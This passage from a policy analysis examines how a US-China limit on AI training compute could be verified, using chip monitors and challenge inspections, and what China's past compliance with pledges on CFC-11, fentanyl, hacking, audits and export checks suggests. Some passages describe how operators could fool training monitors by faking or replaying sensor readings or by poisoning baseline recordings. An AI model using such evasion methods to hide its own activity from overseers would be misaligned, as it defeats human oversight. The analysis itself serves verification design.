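A chip's built-in sensors can provide similar information. In an earlier 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari, a classifier using only these readings identified training with 98 percent accuracy on nine types of chip. Data centers could collect the readings without new hardware, and China's monitoring platform could in principle do the same. But Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the readings pass through software the operator controls, and that the operator could invent them or replay old ones. Beijing might accept that risk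 with its own companies, since it can punish them, but a foreign government would want its own probe.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that learns the electrical pattern of permitted work on the operator's own chip and raises an alarm when the pattern changes, so it does not need examples of forbidden work. In recordings from one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

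The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is good for one chip, but a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of them by looking only for alarms on thousands of chips at once, because a large run needs many chips to work together. Nobody has yet tested this on a cluster.

Inspectors would also have to supervise the recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training, with no alarms to reveal the problem. The monitor also has to learn each type of chip separately, so results from an H200 are weak evidence of how it would perform on Huawei's chips.

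On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo, a hardware engineering company. Companies are building larger prototypes. Amodo's pilot uses network taps and repeats calculations on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing has a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including failures.

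The companies' own descriptions show that this work is at an early stage. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* rates the security of the servers that repeat calculations, the installation of taps and the physical security of sites as "not on track". Attempts to break a system that repeats calculations have not begun. Lucid wants to complete such tests in a working data center within 18 months. All of this equipment uses Nvidia chips, so even successful tests would not show whether the methods work on the Chinese chips that an agreement would increasingly have to cover.

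### What China's own platform could contribute

Chinese and Western researchers have begun working together on these methods. In a paper published on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues examine how to turn general goals for AI into specific claims that another country can check. They describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. They note that some methods are more mature than others, and that governments and companies would have to help test them.

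The Chinese state's monitoring platform could contribute most to oversight, if oversight means people examining sites and records. Foreign inspectors could use its workload data to choose which sites to visit, such as those where chips ran steadily for weeks although the operator had declared no training. They would still have to confirm the data themselves.

For the platform to support proof, operators would have to hash their records as they created them, before anyone in Beijing could edit the records, and send the hashes abroad at the same time. They would also have to record what the chips computed, information the platform does not collect.

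The platform is least able to replace infrastructure that foreign governments can trust, such as taps and sensors. It could schedule the installation of these devices and report faults, but a foreign government would learn little from a device connected to the outside world only through a Chinese ministry.

*A system overview* notes that a hash may fail to match because the operator cheated, the software had an error or a stray particle flipped a bit in a chip's memory. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon make the agreement collapse, but the checks would deter nobody if operators could blame every mismatch on a fault. The draft recommends that both sides learn the normal error rate through testing, then agree on how much more the operator has to disclose at each stage of an investigation.

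### Inspecting a suspicious building

None of these devices can find a data center that China has not declared. For that, an agreement would need challenge inspections, in which one government demands access to a particular site because it suspects a violation. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review include them.

The United States might begin by asking China about a building with unexplained cooling towers, using a channel like the one planned for AI incidents, which Lim and Kok (2026) describe in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China might have a simple explanation. If its answer was unconvincing, the United States could request an inspection.

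Speed would be important because an operator could stop a training run and erase its logs within minutes, but even fast inspection procedures take days. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive, but it then has up to 108 hours to let them into the suspected site.

Hiding the data center itself would be much harder. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 1,250 servers, and inspectors waiting to enter could watch the exits. Even if the operator removed the servers, the power lines and cooling equipment would still be there. An agreement should therefore ban large undeclared data centers, so that inspectors do not have to prove what they were used for. The example limit, which bans only undeclared training runs, would need an extra rule for this.

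Such a rule would also make inspections less intrusive. Inspectors would only need to check whether a building held more than a certain number of AI chips, and the host could cover other equipment or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. Beijing or Washington might reject even these limited inspections at a military base.

Challenge inspections also depend on good information about where to look. If analysts had 40 equally suspicious buildings, one of which contained a secret cluster, and the agreement allowed ten inspections a year, they would have only a one-in-four chance of choosing the right building that year. To improve those odds, they would have to narrow the list using satellite images, procurement records and informants, and Beijing would learn something from each request about what American intelligence could see.

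Beijing could order provincial police to open a warehouse that a local government was protecting, but it could also refuse to do so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could make refusing an inspection a violation in itself. This would deter a government from refusing just to gain time. But a government may also keep inspectors out to protect secrets unrelated to the banned activity, as Iraq did. Washington could reasonably conclude that a refusal came from China's leadership, but it would still not know what was in the building.

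## What earlier agreements with China show

China has never agreed to a compute limit, so the closest evidence of how it would behave under one is its record on other promises. Five are useful because outsiders tried to check whether China was keeping them. They concern a gas that damages the ozone layer, fentanyl, commercial hacking, audits of Chinese companies listed in New York, and visits to Chinese buyers of controlled American goods. International nuclear inspectors also work in China, but only at civilian sites it has volunteered, so their visits are weak evidence of whether it would open a site it wanted to keep closed.

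### CFC-11

Manufacturers made insulating foam with CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out its production by 2010. China joined the treaty in 1991, received about $150 million from an international fund to close its CFC plants, and announced in 2007 that it had stopped ordinary production ahead of schedule.

The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and China's reports showed nothing wrong. But CFC-11, one of those chemicals, drifts across borders, so other countries can measure it without asking China. In May 2018, scientists reported that global CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although they should have been falling.

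Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise to eastern China using readings from stations on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations measure the air frequently, and the readings jump when the wind brings a polluted plume. The researchers used computer models of the winds to work out where the gas came from. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, probably from new, unreported production, according to a summary by Nature Asia.

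The air measurements could not show which industry was responsible for the emissions, but there was other evidence from inside China. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, a campaign group and the New York Times had reported that Chinese foam makers were still using the gas, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants.

The same stations later recorded a fall in emissions. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (Park et al., 2021) estimated that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, back to its pre-2013 level. Eastern China probably accounted for about 60 percent of the global decline, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*.

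Foreign pressure may not fully explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Park and colleagues also found that emissions of two chemicals linked to CFC-11 production fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11, which suggests that production dropped during 2017 and 2018. Some of that drop may have come before scientists reported the global rise in emissions. Beijing was already sending inspection teams to polluting provinces in those years, and they may have closed some of the plants for reasons other than foreign pressure.

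Nothing suggests that China's leaders wanted the illegal production, which saved foam makers money and embarrassed the government abroad. The government failed to enforce the law on a large scale, though it was able to stop the production once it tried. Outsiders discovered the failure because they had a measurement that neither the factories nor the government could alter.

But the measurement was slow and incomplete. The rise in eastern China explained only about 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, and the existing stations could not locate the rest. The Conversation (2019) noted these gaps in the network, which the treaty's members later agreed to fill. The study that located the source came about six years after the rise began. In that time, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete the example run of 10^26 FLOP seven times.

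### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a few milligrams can kill. Before 2019, China controlled 25 variants one by one, so chemists could stay within the law by slightly altering the molecule. At a dinner with President Trump in December 2018, Xi agreed to control the whole class of drugs, and the rule took effect on 1 May 2019. That November, a court in Hebei convicted nine people of trafficking fentanyl to the United States, after a joint investigation by Chinese police and American agents.

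Sellers in China had been mailing fentanyl directly to American buyers, so American officials could check the results at their own border by counting the parcels they seized. US officials have since said that these direct shipments fell to almost nothing. Better hiding could also have reduced seizures, but smugglers had little reason to keep mailing fentanyl because they could ship the ingredients to Mexico instead.

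Total fentanyl seizures by US Customs and Border Protection, however, rose from about 1.3 tonnes in fiscal year 2019 to about 12 tonnes in fiscal year 2023, nearly all at the Mexican border. Seizures depend partly on how hard officers look, but deaths involving synthetic opioids also rose, from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022. Criminal groups in Mexico were making the drug from precursor chemicals, most of which came from China, according to American officials.

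The Chinese ban did not cause all of this shift, since Mexican groups were already expanding production before 2019. But the ban shows how Beijing could do what it had literally promised while the harm continued. Xi had promised to control fentanyl, and the direct trade in it collapsed. Many of the precursors, however, were legal chemicals with other uses. A customs officer in Texas who finds a bag of finished pills can't tell which Chinese factory supplied the ingredients.

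A compute limit could fail in a similar way if developers split large runs into smaller ones or trained in countries outside the agreement. Beijing could then truthfully report no undeclared runs above the threshold in China.

The US and Chinese governments have argued ever since over whether the precursor trade reflects weak enforcement or official tolerance. In 2024 a US House committee reported that China had given tax rebates to companies exporting fentanyl ingredients and related drugs. The Chinese government rejected the accusation. The rebates would be evidence of official support if officials knew what they were paying for, but China gives export rebates on thousands of products, and a tax office might grant them without checking how foreign buyers use a chemical.

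Cooperation has also depended on unrelated disputes. China suspended talks on drugs with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two governments resumed them after a summit in November 2023, and China placed controls on three more precursors the following year. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl, then halved them that November in return for China limiting precursor exports to North America.

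American customs officers kept making seizures throughout the suspension because they did not need China's help. Inspectors in a Chinese data center would need Beijing's permission to stay, and Beijing could send them home over a dispute about Taiwan even if it had not broken the compute limit.

### Commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014, and in the weeks before Xi's visit it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets.

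Private security companies could look for traces of Chinese hackers in their customers' networks, even though no inspector could watch the hackers at work. One American company, FireEye, reviewed 262 break-ins since 2013 by 72 groups it believed were based in China. In June 2016 it reported that such break-ins had fallen by about 90 percent in two years.

It is hard to credit the pledge with the whole decline. FireEye dated the start to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and found the steepest drop in the summer before it. The threat of sanctions could explain the summer drop. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and campaigning against corruption, which probably made it riskier for military hackers to sell stolen secrets on the side. Public exposure may have persuaded other groups to stop or to change their methods.

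Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mostly at companies that paid for its services, and it might have missed a group that switched to unfamiliar tools. Another American security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its customers, five technology companies and two drug companies, in the three weeks after the pledge. CrowdStrike said it blocked the attempts, the first of which came the day after the announcement.

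The pledge's wording also made it hard to verify, because whether a theft was allowed depended on whom it was meant to help. The pledge allowed stealing a jet engine design to help an air force, but not to help an aircraft manufacturer. Investigators can often tell which group broke into a network, but they rarely see who receives the files. The example compute limit avoids this problem because it applies regardless of a run's purpose.

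By late 2018, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its promise. That December, US prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with stealing data from technology companies and their clients over more than a decade. Prosecutors said the two had worked with the Tianjin office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2021, the United States and its allies accused hackers working for the same ministry of exploiting Microsoft's email software. Beijing denied both accusations.

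If the accusations are right, this was a deliberate violation, at least by the intelligence ministry. Most plausibly, the leadership reduced the theft when sanctions seemed likely, then let a more careful agency do more of it as relations worsened. The US government imposed large tariffs on China during 2018, so by then Beijing had less to gain from restraint.

The security companies' counts suggested that hacking had fallen, but they could not show whether China's leaders had given it up for good or were waiting to resume. Inspections under a compute limit would have the same weakness. Several years of clean inspections would be good evidence that China had complied during those years, but weaker evidence of what its leaders would do after a crisis.

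### Company audits

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. Since 2002, American law has required a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect those auditors, including those abroad. China let its companies raise money in New York but refused to let the board inspect their auditors, citing sovereignty and state secrets. A 2013 agreement to share audit papers for investigations produced little.

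Congress increased the pressure to allow audit inspections in 2020, after the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee admitted inventing about $300 million of sales. A new law would ban US trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021, the PCAOB formally found that China was blocking its inspections. The finding covered 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, which audited more than 170 Chinese companies, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*.

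Beijing then prepared for inspections. In April 2022, its securities regulator proposed dropping a requirement that Chinese officials lead on-site inspections of overseas-listed companies' records. On 12 August, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing listing costs and low trading volume. Two weeks later, China signed an agreement giving the board access.

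The board tested the agreement from September to November 2022, doing its on-site work in Hong Kong, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB'S Vacating 2021 Determination Under HFCAA Lowers the Risk of Delisting* (2022). Its inspectors saw complete, unredacted audit papers and could take what they needed back to the United States. They could also question anyone involved in an audit, although the Chinese regulator helped arrange the interviews, according to the law firm Orrick (2022). In December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction and said it had gained full access for the first time.

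Inspectors with access to the audits had already found numerous deficiencies, according to Vedder Price's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report*. Reports published in May 2023 described serious problems in all four of the audits inspectors examined at KPMG's mainland firm and three of the four at PwC's Hong Kong firm. The PCAOB continued inspecting in 2023 and 2024 and made no new finding of obstruction. If China obstructs it again, the PCAOB can reconsider its decision at any time, without waiting for a yearly review.

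This is the best evidence that one decision in Beijing can open records across a whole industry. Audit firms could not have opened them on their own, because handing over papers without permission could have broken Chinese law. Once the leadership had agreed, inspectors could read unredacted papers and send them abroad despite the laws on secrets and data. Many of the same laws would cover a data center's training logs.

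The case is limited evidence because the state-owned companies left. PetroChina and China Life were among the companies whose papers Beijing had most reason to protect, and they could leave the New York exchange before routine inspections began. Whatever their reasons, the board got full access to a smaller and probably less sensitive group of companies. China could prepare for a compute agreement in the same way, by moving military and intelligence work to separate data centers and then demanding an exemption for them.

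Audit papers are also easier to inspect than chips. Firms can send the papers to Hong Kong, where American inspectors can read them without visiting the mainland. Firms could send training logs there too, but someone would still have to visit a data center in, say, Inner Mongolia to count the chips and check that the logs came from those chips.

### Visits to buyers of American goods

Of the five cases, the export checks most resemble a data center inspection. Officers from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visit a Chinese buyer to see whether controlled goods are where they should be and whether the buyer is using them as promised. They can visit only if China's commerce ministry schedules it.

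Chinese officials frustrated these visits for years, then agreed on procedures for them in April 2004. By that October, American teams were meeting no resistance and had found no diverted goods, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, notes that the agreement is classified. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether China kept to the terms. The GAO also reported in 2008 that the Commerce Department had stopped it from publishing the number of checks. The department argued that the figures could show violators where it was looking.

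Cooperation later broke down. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, said the Chinese ministry had routinely "constrained" the checks, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). By October 2022, China had not allowed one for more than two years.

That month, BIS introduced penalties for delayed checks. It keeps an Unverified List of buyers it has been unable to check, who face extra paperwork, and an Entity List of buyers who need a licence that may be hard to get. Under the new policy, if BIS cannot complete a check within 60 days of requesting it, it adds the buyer to the Unverified List. If the host government is to blame and another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List, as Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains.

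The policy can therefore punish a company for its government's behaviour. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), acknowledges that the reasons may be outside the company's control. The policy gave Chinese companies a strong reason to lobby their commerce ministry. BIS put 31 Chinese organisations, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory, on the Unverified List the same day, and their second 60 days began immediately.

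China responded quickly. In early December a senior American official described a "change in attitude" at the ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022). BIS completed more than 90 checks in about seven months and more than 130 within a year of the policy, according to the same publication's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023) and *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

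The end of the pandemic could also explain why checks resumed. China had strict travel limits for most of the period without checks, and lifting them in December 2022 and January 2023 would have made visits easier under any policy. However, American officials noticed the ministry's new attitude before China reopened its borders, so the threat probably had an effect of its own.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives yearly figures for checks made after goods have shipped. The US government's fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2023 started a week before the new policy.

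| US fiscal year | Checks selected, mainland China and Hong Kong | Share of exports |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 0.0054% |
| 2021 | 84 | 0.0041% |
| 2022 | 62 | 0.0031% |
| 2023 | 238 | 0.0125% |
| 2024 | 174 | 0.0097% |

The number of checks nearly quadrupled after the policy, then fell by about a quarter in 2024. The figures count checks BIS selected, including some it never carried out. They also include Hong Kong, which probably explains why the table shows 84 checks in 2021, when the mainland allowed none. BIS decides how many checks to request, so the fall in 2024 does not show that China became less cooperative.

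Some of the failures were American, and they would have let Chinese buyers escape scrutiny even if China had cooperated fully. Of the 642 checks selected over the five years, 99 were still open in BIS's records when the auditors looked, and BIS had never carried out 23 of those. Its managers did not know about the backlog until the auditors told them. In 13 cases, BIS had not put Chinese parties on its internal watch list after an unsatisfactory check.

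Even in the best year, BIS selected only 238 of 1.9 million exports for checks. If one in a thousand had been diverted and officers had chosen at random, they would have had about a 21 percent chance of finding at least one diverted export. Officers do much better by choosing suspicious buyers, but the checks are still a way to investigate particular companies, not to measure how much diversion there is.

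A compute agreement would need fewer visits for good coverage. A programme the size of fiscal 2023's could have visited each site on China's national platform with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents once in a year. But a member of Congress said in February 2026 that BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad for the whole world. These officers mostly check whether goods are present, and finding out what 10,000 chips have computed takes much longer.

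At the same hearing, lawmakers asked whether China was again delaying checks, in some cases for a year. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, said he had "not yet seen evidence" of long delays, according to Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* (2026). But even good access to licensed buyers does little to help BIS find smuggled chips, because the buyers of smuggled chips do not appear in the licence records that BIS uses to choose its visits.

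### Scoring the five cases

The scores below are rough judgments of how well Beijing enforced each promise and how well outsiders could tell.

| Case | Enforcement | Verifiability | Signal that Beijing did not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Weak until about 2017, then strong | High for eastern China, but years late | Gas in the air over South Korea and Japan |
| Fentanyl | Strong for the finished drug, weak for precursors | High for direct shipments, low for precursors | Seizures at the American border |
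| Commercial hacking | Apparently strong at first, then abandoned | Medium, because purpose was hard to prove | Traces in victims' networks |
| Company audits | Strong once Beijing agreed | High since 2022, for companies still listed | None for the contents of audit papers |
| Export checks | Strong control over access, unknown for diversion | High for buyers visited, low overall | Sales records, but not how buyers used the goods |

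Stronger enforcement did not mean easier verification. Outsiders could detect the CFC-11 emissions while Beijing was failing to prevent them. In the audit case, Beijing had firm control over the firms throughout and for years used it to keep inspectors out.

In the CFC-11, fentanyl and hacking cases, the banned activity sent something across China's border that foreign laboratories, customs officers or victims could detect. The operator of a training run can keep the model, logs and results inside one building, so nothing has to cross the border.

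Satellites can, however, detect compute at an earlier stage, when a large data center is still under construction. This signal comes faster than the one for CFC-11, but it shows only that a run is possible. Verifying a limit on the size of data centers would therefore resemble the CFC-11 case, while verifying a limit on what happens inside them would be more like the audits, where outsiders had to rely on access.

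In the audit and export cases, refusal of access was the only thing outsiders could always observe. The US government gained access by setting a penalty for refusal in advance, and neither penalty required proof that a company had cheated. A compute agreement could do the same, but with much shorter deadlines. The export policy's two 60-day periods total 120 days, long enough for a site with 100,000 H100s to complete the example run four times.

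The penalties also worked because Chinese companies wanted something the United States controlled, either its investors' money or its technology. Chips would give the United States similar leverage in enforcing a compute limit, but that leverage is shrinking as Chinese companies turn to Huawei. Washington also did not have to open American audit firms or factories to Chinese inspectors in return. Under a shared compute limit, Beijing could set penalties for American delays too.
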